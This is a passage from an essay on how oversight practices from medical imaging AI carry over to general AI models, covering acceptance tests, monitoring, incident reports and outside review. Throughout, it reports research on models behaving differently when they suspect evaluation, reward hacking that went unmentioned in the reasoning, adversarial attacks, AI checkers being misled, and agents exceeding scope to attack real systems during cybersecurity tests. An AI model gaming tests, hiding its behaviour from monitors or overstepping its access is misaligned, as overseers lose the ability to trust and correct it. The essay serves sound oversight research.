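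Lee and colleagues classed 109 of the 182 recalls as "diagnostic or measurement errors", far more than the 44 for delays or loss of function, which seems to contradict all this. But the category is broad and relies on the cause the manufacturer gave. Lin and colleagues give an example of a recall reason for each of their 40 devices, and most of the errors there are faults a user could spot in a single case. Images could appear flipped, software could open another patient's scan for comparison, and a program could miscalculate a radiation dose. Two more products gave false results because of faulty chemicals. Only one example, a device with "low sensitivity", looks like software missing the disease it was supposed to find.

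A shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence that imaging AI is safe. The Derby radiologists needed a count of errors across thousands of cases, rather than any single report, to judge their mammography product unsafe.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on any substantial change in the training data or in where and how hospitals use the device. They also want companies to check whether similar patients get similar results. This would give regulators information about groups of patients, which individual reports lack. But companies can report only the changes they know about, and they may not hear that a hospital has upgraded its X-ray units.

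### Should the maker or the hospital keep watch?

Manufacturers told the FDA that the existing rules are enough. They already have to run a quality system that handles complaints, collects feedback and corrects faulty products. AdvaMed, a trade group, wrote that the answer is "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Some lawyers say the FDA may lack the power to do more. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, argues that imposing special duties only on AI devices would require a change in the law, and asks what authority the FDA would have to impose new conditions on products it has already cleared.

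The American Hospital Association doesn't want a separate system either, but it disagrees that current reporting works. It told the FDA that the categories of malfunction, injury and death don't cover risks specific to AI, such as drift. The association wants the closest monitoring for the riskiest devices, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It also warns that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff and equipment to manage complex AI, so any rule that puts the work on hospitals would burden them most. The telehealth group ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable for generative AI, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

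The manufacturers' argument is weakest where it relies on complaints, since clinicians can only complain about failures they have noticed. Data from the devices themselves gives it stronger support. The endoscope maker Olympus told the FDA that manufacturers already collect device logs. A company that compared flag rates across its customers could notice a jump at every site with a particular scanner upgrade. But the company usually doesn't know which patients turned out to have cancer, and it has a commercial reason not to look too hard for failures.

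Hospitals have the diagnoses, or can get them, and they know when they have bought a new scanner. Each hospital has too few cases to notice a fall in sensitivity quickly, but ten breast screening units that pooled their results could notice one in a tenth of the time that one unit would need. Neither manufacturers nor hospitals can monitor performance well alone, so it makes sense for manufacturers to watch the scores at all their sites, for hospitals to supply the outcomes, and for an independent body to combine the two.

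ECRI's contract could become a version of this. ECRI says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. It has extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, but that network will have the same difficulty with missed diagnoses as MAUDE. The hospital data should be more useful. Twelve months is long enough to learn about brain bleeds and broken necks, which doctors usually confirm within days, but too short for most interval cancers.

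The hospital still has to act on what monitoring finds, whoever does the monitoring. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told the conference that health systems should decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management suggests this means naming who can override the software immediately, suspend it across a unit, and declare it safe to use again. Schabacker also doubted that a required human check protects patients much on its own, because a clinician can satisfy the requirement with a brief glance at an X-ray. A hospital that relies on such a check needs to measure how often the check catches serious errors.

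## How does supervising a general AI model differ from supervising an imaging tool?

A hospital with enough cases can measure how often a radiologist's check catches serious errors. This kind of oversight depends on five conditions that hold in imaging but that people who supervise general AI models can't take for granted.

| Condition | Example from imaging | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The task is bounded | The hip-fracture model only had to say whether a hip was broken | A test set that covers most of the task |
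| A verdict arrives later | A biopsy, or two years without an interval cancer | Counting the software's mistakes |
| There are many similar cases | More than 100,000 women in the MASAI trial | Error rates, and a search for groups with more errors |
| People can do the task themselves | Two radiologists read each mammogram | A second opinion, and a fallback if the software fails |
| The system does not react to observation | A scan gets the same score in an audit as in the clinic | Test results that apply to real use |

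### A task without clear limits

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same chatbot may translate a letter for one person and check a contract for another. The FDA could authorise the eye-screening software IDx-DR for use on certain patients with one camera, but nobody can describe a chatbot's uses so briefly, or build a test set that covers them all.

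This would matter less if a model that did well on hard tasks could also be trusted with easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested that with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model tried every question six times.

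The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because many of their errors came from getting the same few questions wrong repeatedly.

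The result also doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original question, and all four were right on only 63%, even though the researchers had dropped the questions that more than one person got wrong. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had failed, so the models would presumably do better on ordinary easy questions.

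The more important finding for a supervisor is that people and models struggle with different things. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the kinds that people found easier tended to be harder for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. Choosing questions to defeat models probably exaggerated this reversal, but a supervisor who checks only the tasks that look difficult would still check many of the wrong ones.

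### What happened in Go

A bounded task doesn't guarantee reliability either. The board game Go allows only a limited set of moves, and programs have played it better than any human champion for years. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that such programs lose to an odd strategy that would not trouble a human amateur. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not defend the ring in time. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

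Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training, after which it never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, with 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, its win rate rose to 92%. They then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the program learned to stop it. The final version beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of its games. Building the program on a different kind of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

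The defences made attacks harder to find and less successful when KataGo searched further ahead before each move. But the best adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo searched very deeply, which is a poor result for a program that no human could beat by normal play.

These programs are now more than two years old, and the study is limited evidence of how well the general models of 2026 resist attack. It does point to a difference from medicine in how users behave. Patients don't try to fool an X-ray reader, so a hospital mostly needs to worry about rare cases that turn up by chance. Users of a general model may search for an input that makes it fail, and the model's average score is a poor guide to how soon they will find one.

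### How soon, and how surely, an answer can be checked

A general model gives answers in many fields, and the time it takes to find out whether an answer was right varies enormously.

| Answer | When a verdict arrives | How sure it is |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof in a formal language | Almost at once | Practically certain |
| A computer program with automatic tests | Within minutes | Covers only what the tests check |
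| A brain scan with a suspected bleed | Usually within days | Fairly sure |
| A screening mammogram | Months, or up to two years if the result was clear | Fairly sure, though some cancers take longer to appear |
| Advice on a company's or government's strategy | Often never | Nobody sees what the alternative would have led to |

Proofs are the best case for supervision. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. But they don't need to trust the model or follow its reasoning, and its past error rate doesn't matter.

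Automatic tests of computer code are nearly as fast but much easier to pass in the wrong way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had to make a program run faster. The model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the part that the test timed. A supervisor who looked only at the measured time would have overestimated the improvement.

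Suppose a company follows a model's advice to enter a new market and loses money. The advice may still have been good, since staying out might have cost more. Medical researchers have the same problem with individual patients, and solve it by randomly assigning thousands of similar patients to different treatments. The company can't run a trial like that because it can't repeat its decision thousands of times.

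All five rows may describe the same model. Seeing its proofs pass a checker may lead a person to trust its business advice more, even though the checker tested only the proofs.

### Many cases, but few alike

Popular general models handle far more cases than any hospital, but it is hard to decide which of those cases to group together when measuring performance. A breast screening unit needs about 69 cancers to notice a ten-point fall in its software's sensitivity, and those cancers all test the same ability. If a law firm gives a general model 69 pieces of work, each may be a different task.

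When cases are similar, an auditor can also use one strange error to warn of others, as the hip-fracture audit did with abnormal bone. This works only if a model that fails on one case tends to fail on others like it.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, failures clustered only weakly within each family of four related questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures within a family had been unrelated, it would have got all four questions right 77.4% of the time, compared with the actual 80.5%. For the best 12 models, most families with any failure had just one question that the model failed, and it answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who found a failure and wrote three close variants would therefore often see the model pass all three, and might wrongly dismiss the failure as a fluke.

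In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models rarely failed the other three. Something about that question must have been hard for the models, but the reviewers who compared the four questions had judged them equivalent.

Broader groups were more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon reliably solved 97.5% of the families about mathematics and following rules, but only 69.9% of those about images. A supervisor can learn which kinds of work to trust less, though this is much less precise than knowing to send patients with Paget's disease to a radiologist.

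### Who can still do the task?

A radiologist can read a mammogram without AI, so hospitals can have radiologists check the software and take over if it breaks. People can check a general model the same way for much everyday work. For example, someone who writes English well can judge a draft letter.

Some tasks given to a general AI model are too hard for its supervisors to do themselves. Few mathematicians, for example, could have produced the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That did little harm because a proof checker could verify the proof, but most fields have no similar tool.

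Other tasks, such as those in which AI agents carry out long sequences of actions, produce too much for a person to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one frontier AI typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The hospital equivalent would be using a second AI to check the first one's reading of a scan. But different models can share a weakness, as with the spatial question that 15 models failed.

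The reviewer may also have less written reasoning to check in future. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes.

Imaging networks never wrote down their reasoning, but hospitals have still supervised them by comparing their outputs with later diagnoses. Being unable to see a model's reasoning is therefore most serious when no later result will show whether its answer was right, because the reasoning may be the only evidence of whether the answer was sound.

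### Models that suspect a test

An imaging classifier calculates a score from a scan. It has no information about whether a doctor or an auditor will read the result, so the same scan normally gets the same score in both cases. The pneumonia networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, so tests on images that look different from a hospital's own can give misleading results. A hospital can largely avoid this problem by testing the software on its own current scans.

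General models can detect signs that they may be in a test, such as the task's wording or details that look artificial. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within months.

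Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test episodes, testers will find misbehaviour in only 0.4% of them (4% × 10%). Running ten times as many episodes would only measure that 0.4% more precisely. The rate in real use could be close to 10%, because the model would presumably be less suspicious there.

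Those numbers are invented. AISI's 96% is the share of episodes in which the model considered the possibility, and a model can do that without behaving differently. How much the suspicion changes its behaviour is more important, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The clearest sign of a change comes from peralice, who gave two models a programming task that they could cheat on. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a benchmark that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating about fivefold.

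*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found a smaller difference in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other dangerous tasks. Suspecting a test may not have caused the safer behaviour, because the tasks that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, but guessed that the test required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

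*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the score. The models seem to have been responding to guesses, some of them wrong, about what the testers wanted.

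A model may also wrongly treat real people as part of a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nobody would get hurt.

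A test score can thus be too high or too low, and testers can't apply one standard correction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which the size and direction of evaluation awareness's effect varied between models. It also cites work suggesting that models can behave more safely in tests without mentioning that they are being tested. Testers who look for signs of suspicion in a model's reasoning would miss those cases.

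Anthropic also looks for such signs inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), it found internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, which readers of the audit most need to know.

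### Are these only differences of degree?

The contrast with medicine is less sharp than the five conditions suggest, because verdicts on scans are also late and incomplete, and the AI's output can influence them.

The other conditions also hold only partly. A software upgrade in Aberdeen changed the mammogram images, which showed that reading them was a less bounded task than it had seemed. The hip-fracture audit had only six similar cases to work with. And radiologists can't fully do the task themselves in cases where the AI gives its top score to a cancer they have already looked at and cleared.

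How well the conditions hold depends at least as much on what people use a general model for as on the model itself, and some uses meet them fairly well. The American College of Radiology's registry, for example, uses commercial language models to extract findings from radiologists' reports. The task is narrow, and there are many similar reports. A person can check any answer within a minute by reading the report, and there is no obvious reason a model would behave differently in a test.

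This objection is right about most of the differences. More data, more time or a narrower task can often make a general model as easy to supervise as an AI that reads mammograms. The objection is weaker for strategic advice, because waiting longer doesn't help if nobody will ever find out whether the advice was right. It is also weaker for models that behave differently when tested, because more results from the same tests don't correct the error.

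Even that problem has a precedent in medicine, though in radiologists rather than software. They seem to do worse in mammogram experiments than in routine screening. Researchers discovered this by comparing the experiments with everyday work, and Hsu and Arnesen made essentially the same comparison for AI agents.

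## Which oversight practices carry over to general AI models?

Hospitals and regulators use eight main practices to oversee imaging AI, and most of them can work for general models with some changes. A hospital approves, tests and monitors a product, but a company that uses a general model has to approve, test and monitor it separately for each job, because nobody can test everything the model can do.

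| Practice | What it needs | Verdict for general models |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on intended use | A task that someone can describe, and a way to enforce the limit | Carries over if altered: limit each job, and restrict the model's access |
| Acceptance tests on local cases | Similar past cases with known answers | Carries over |
| Hunting for the worst error | Errors that share a cause | Carries over if altered: use software to search far more cases |
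| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | A person who can do the task in reasonable time | Fails for long tasks and for tasks beyond the supervisor |
| Dividing cases by measured ability | An error rate for each kind of case | Carries over if altered: also consider how easily people can check the answer |
| Watching output rates | A steady mix of cases | Carries over if altered: add a fixed set of requests |
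| Blind checks on a random sample | A person who can judge the answer, and errors that aren't too rare | Carries over if altered: add searches for rare, serious errors |
| Change control with incident reports | Notice of each change, and failures that people can recognise | Carries over |

### Limits and tests for each job

A company can limit a general model to a job as narrow as the one the FDA authorised for IDx-DR, such as reviewing employment contracts in one state. But unlike eye-screening software, which can only grade photographs, an AI agent with internet access can do many things nobody asked for. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI, which ran the exercise, had deliberately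 left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. So besides setting a written limit, a company using an agent has to withhold any access, passwords and tools that the job doesn't require.

Acceptance tests need fewer changes. A law firm can run a model on its own past work, much as researchers in Aberdeen ran software on stored mammograms. If the model makes no serious errors on 300 representative cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 1%. The firm's files are probably not in the model's training data, and they are real work. This helps because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The result applies only to the job the firm tested, so a model that passes on contracts could still be bad at tax advice.

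### Searching for the worst error

The hip-fracture auditor found a dangerous group of cases by noticing that several errors involved abnormal bone. General models' failures seem to fall into less distinct groups, so one strange error is less useful for predicting others.

Other parts of the medical audit still work. Testers can rank possible failures by the harm they would do if they know the job, without any clustering. Testers of general models can also search for failures more widely than a hospital, which has only the scans of its own patients. They can have software write thousands of requests overnight and keep changing the ones that come closest to causing a failure. The researchers who beat superhuman Go programs searched in a similar way. They kept finding new attacks after each round of repairs, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

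Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve, because once models score near the maximum, a test can't measure how much more capable the next one is. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less sure than before that the risk from automated AI research was low, partly because its best tests of models' ability to do such research had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

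### Who should judge first?

A radiologist can guard against automation bias by reading a scan, which takes minutes, before looking at the AI's output. General models take on much longer jobs. In a June progress report, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to verify. A supervisor who did such a project first would have no use for the agent, so this practice doesn't carry over to much of the work that makes general models valuable.

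The supervisor can still decide beforehand which requirements a good answer must meet. A programmer can write the tests before seeing the code, and a lawyer can list the clauses a contract needs. This offers some protection against a fluent but wrong answer, though only on the points the supervisor thought of.

On short tasks, people can still form their own judgment before seeing the model's answer, but they should not share that judgment with the model. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which users gave the model plausible but wrong advice about how to do a task. The model's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, and warning it about bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. Hospitals don't have this problem with an imaging classifier, because it receives the scan and not the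 radiologist's opinion.

### Which jobs to hand over

Deferral systems such as CoDoC rely on the AI's score. A general model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for that score if the model answers confidently when it should decline, as many models did in the Radiology's Last Exam test. A company can instead measure the model's error rate on each type of work and assign it the types it does well.

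The company should also consider whether it can catch the model's errors. Suppose a model gets 5% of its code changes and 5% of its strategy memos wrong. If automatic tests catch four in five of the faulty code changes, only 1% of all changes go through with a fault. If nobody can tell which memos are wrong, the full 5% go through. The company might reasonably let the model write the code and have people write the memos. People might write worse memos, but the company couldn't measure that either.

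### Counting and sampling

Counting a model's outputs is as easy as counting a scanner's. It can reveal that a safeguard has stopped working, as the Mayo Clinic learned when the weekly count for two of its algorithms fell to zero. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap seems to have affected the company's protection against chemical and biological weapons. If the classifier was skipping some requests, counting the requests it processed might have revealed the fault much sooner.

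A change in how often a general model gives a certain kind of output is harder to interpret than it is for an imaging model, because people keep finding new uses for general models. If a contract model starts flagging 30% of contracts instead of 10%, the firm may have a new client with bad contracts. Sending the model the same set of requests every day would help show whether the model itself has changed, since a new client can't affect those results.

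Checks by a person who hasn't seen the model's answer also carry over, if that person can judge the work. These checks estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes well but are nearly useless for finding rare disasters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access.

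Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent's help. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Staff identified that set in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

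Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have had roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them, so a targeted search was the only practical way to find them. Random sampling is also a weak check on whether the search missed any. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan excluded and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, which would still allow for up to about 470,000 transcripts with missed incidents.

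### Changes and incidents

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so an error rate measured on last year's model may no longer apply. A company should therefore repeat its acceptance test whenever the model changes. It should also repeat the test when it rewrites the model's instructions or connects a new tool, since either could change the model's results, as the scanner upgrade did in Aberdeen.

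Incident reports may work better for general models than for imaging software. A hospital that learns of one missed cancer can't easily find others elsewhere, but an AI developer that keeps transcripts can search them for similar cases, as Anthropic did. Outsiders can also publish their own accounts. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident in August, and in October released a further report alongside Anthropic's analysis. Readers can compare the two, which they can't do when a database holds only the manufacturer's explanation.

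Bad advice can still go unreported, as missed cancers do. Reporting has also depended heavily on companies' willingness to do it. Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices.

### Can a model's explanation serve as a check?

Heat maps did not stop radiologists from accepting wrong suggestions. General models can write out their reasoning, which gives a supervisor much more information than a heat map, but training can make that reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a trick instead of doing the task as intended.

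According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms connected with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

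Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A supervisor can therefore learn a lot from reasoning that mentions a trick, but much less from reasoning that looks innocent. Reasoning is only this informative if developers haven't trained the model to make it look good, which a customer can't verify. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Wherever possible, the supervisor should check the result too.

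### Outside review

For general models, the closest equivalent to the FDA's assessment of a device has been an outside review of a developer's own risk report.

As part of its case, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence that the new ones are unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. This resembles the argument from similarity in a 510(k) clearance and has the same weakness, because small changes can add up over several generations. The company also lists the possibility of sudden changes as models grow among the limitations of its case.

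In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

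Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

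Two assessments published in November drew on much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

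METR's reviews give the public more of the reasoning than many FDA summaries, most of which don't state a device's sensitivity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR has much less power than the FDA, which can refuse to clear a device when the evidence is inadequate. When METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, METR could only publish its opinion.

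### When no supervisor can judge the answer

All these practices ultimately depend on someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers have proposed two methods for tasks where nobody can.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The hope is that the model will learn the task and not the mistakes. This can work if the mistakes follow no pattern, because the correct rule is then easier to learn. Researchers test the method on questions whose answers they already know, and measure how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

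gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

For example, the supervisor might score 60%, while the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the supervisor's labels. Training on the supervisor's labels would then recover 20 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or two-thirds of the gap.

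In the best-known test, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident in answers that differed from the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. The method worked far less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to everyday supervision. Those models are long out of date. The method also can't be relied on to correct a supervisor's consistent mistakes, because the strong model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

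In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. In theory, an honest debater can point out a flaw that the judge would have missed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with debaters who could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the story correctly after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

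Debate may help less when the judge lacks skill rather than information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see. The London arbitrators' dismissal of correct flags on mammograms also suggests caution.

Neither method is ready to replace a competent supervisor. The researchers needed known answers to confirm that the methods worked, and this success may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer.

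### AI that checks AI

A company can also have one model check another's work, which is often the only affordable way to review millions of outputs. Such checkers have a version of automation bias. Liu and Gao asked models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. When a note falsely listed a safety check as present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note falsely listed a check as missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

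Radiologists in the study by Taib and colleagues made a similar mistake. They became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms but worse at finding the cancers it had left unmarked. In both cases, readers had something specific to look at after an alarm but no reason to look after reassurance.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction worked on the first set of code but failed on new code. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. For another model the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

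Having the checker judge first doesn't solve the problem either. Roy and colleagues had four Claude models answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four, abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The researchers can't tell whether the difference was due to the supposed source or to the way the finding was delivered, and 13 cases is a very small sample.

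The models' explanations did not reveal the change. In one case, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as having a normal dome shape. After reading the false finding, it described the dome as lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". It did not mention that its description had changed, so a supervisor who read only the second explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

When a company has a model's work checked, it should keep the model's conclusions from the checker, as a hospital does with an independent second reader. It also needs to measure how often the checker misses errors, for example by planting known ones in the work under review.

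### A contract model in a second state

Suppose a Florida law firm uses a model that finds serious problems in employment contracts better than most Florida lawyers do, and the firm then opens an office in California. Florida courts often enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, but California law makes almost all such clauses void. A leading model would probably account for this well-known difference, but it may miss less famous ones. A contract can also look the same in both states, so its text may not show that the right answer has changed. The numbers below are invented.

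The firm approved the model for Florida, so it treats California as a new use. It collects 200 past California contracts and has two California lawyers review them without seeing the model's output. They find a serious problem in 100 of them. The model finds 82 of those, compared with 95 out of 100 in its Florida test. A typical California lawyer finds 88, so the model is worse than a typical lawyer there, although it was better than most lawyers in Florida.

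A lawyer then reads the 18 contracts whose problems the model missed and notices that 12 involve duties that continue after an employee leaves. The lawyer finds 20 contracts in all with this kind of problem, so the model caught only eight of them. It caught the problem in 74 of the other 80, or 92.5%. The firm can send every contract with such a clause to a California lawyer and let the model review the rest.

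The firm could also try to repair the model. Telling the model to flag more contracts would be like lowering a threshold, and would help if it had detected these clauses but rated them as minor. If the model was applying Florida law, it would need the California rules instead. Either way, the firm should test the repair on new contracts, because it designed the repair around the old ones.

Once the model is in use, the firm needs blind checks. Suppose the firm handles 1,000 California contracts a month, and one in ten has a serious problem. If a lawyer rereads a random 5%, the sample will contain about five problem contracts a month. The firm needs about 69 to notice a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so collecting enough would take nearly 14 months. Rereading a quarter of the contracts would cut the wait to about three months but would use up much of the time the model saves. The firm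 should also repeat its acceptance test when California changes its employment law. Unlike the Aberdeen researchers, it will know when a change is coming, because legislatures announce new laws in advance.

The reference standard is the weakest part of this plan, because most contracts never reach a court and the test has to treat the lawyers' opinion as correct. If the model finds a real problem that both lawyers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. A lawyer should therefore review each problem that only the model flagged, though a persuasive but wrong explanation from the model could mislead the lawyer. A debate between models might help, since the second could cite the California rule that the first got wrong.

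### Do medical lessons breed false confidence?

One objection to borrowing oversight practices from medicine is that they could make general models look safer than they are. A company might run acceptance tests, fill in checklists, receive few incident reports and conclude that it has the risk under control. The test results could also mislead the company if the model behaves differently when tested than in use.

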